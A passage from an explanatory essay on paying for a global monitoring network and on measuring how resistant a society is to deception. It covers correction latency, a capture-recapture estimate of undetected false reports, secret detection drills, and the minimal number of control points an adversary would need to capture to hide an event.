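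Paying for the system every year may be harder than starting it. In a statement to the test ban organisation, the EU shared concerns that a budget frozen in cash terms for 2026 and 2027 would harm upkeep of the monitoring stations. With inflation at 3%, such a budget would buy about 6% less after two years. Governments could also use funding to weaken a channel that embarrasses them, without openly attacking it. An endowment would reduce that risk, but it would need nearly $10 billion to pay out $390 million a year at 4%.

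### How to measure a society's resilience

A society would need some way to tell whether this money had made it harder to deceive. Ferrara proposes several measures:

- authenticity coverage, the share of widely seen media with a verifiable origin;
- correction latency, the time a community takes to agree on whether something is authentic, including how far the correction spreads;
- manipulation susceptibility, the change in people's beliefs or behaviour in controlled tests with fake material;
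- verification load, the effort needed to check claims, including the burden on honest people;
- attribution stability, how reliably people can trace claims to their sources as adversaries adapt.

Authenticity coverage is easy to measure but can mislead. A state that allowed only its own signed broadcasts would score 100%.

Correction latency is a more useful measure. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident after almost 68 hours, and open-source investigators took about nine days to identify the probable attacker in Minab. But a correction also has to reach the people who saw the false report. If it reaches a tenth of those who haven't yet seen it each day, about half of the original audience will still believe the false report after six days, even if investigators exposed it within an hour.

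Correction latency covers only the falsehoods that somebody eventually discovers, so a completely successful deception doesn't affect it. The method biologists use to estimate how many animals they failed to catch can help here. Suppose two teams separately check the same body of news. The first finds 40 false reports, the second finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%, which suggests that it finds about 30% of all false reports. If its 30 reports are about 30% of the total, there are about 100 altogether. The teams found 58 between them, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

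The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy cases, and it leaves out lies that neither team could detect. Drills can test for some of these, because the organisers know what happened. If they arrange 20 harmless events in remote places and people in distant towns learn of only 8, the society detects 40% of events of that kind. The organisers must keep the dates secret, because otherwise everyone will be watching for the events.

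Another useful measure is the smallest number of control points an adversary would have to capture to hide an event. Reliability engineers call such a group of points a minimal cut set. If a depot explosion would show up on a domestic seismometer, a foreign one and two companies' satellites, the adversary would need to capture only one point, rather than four, if a single government could influence all four owners.
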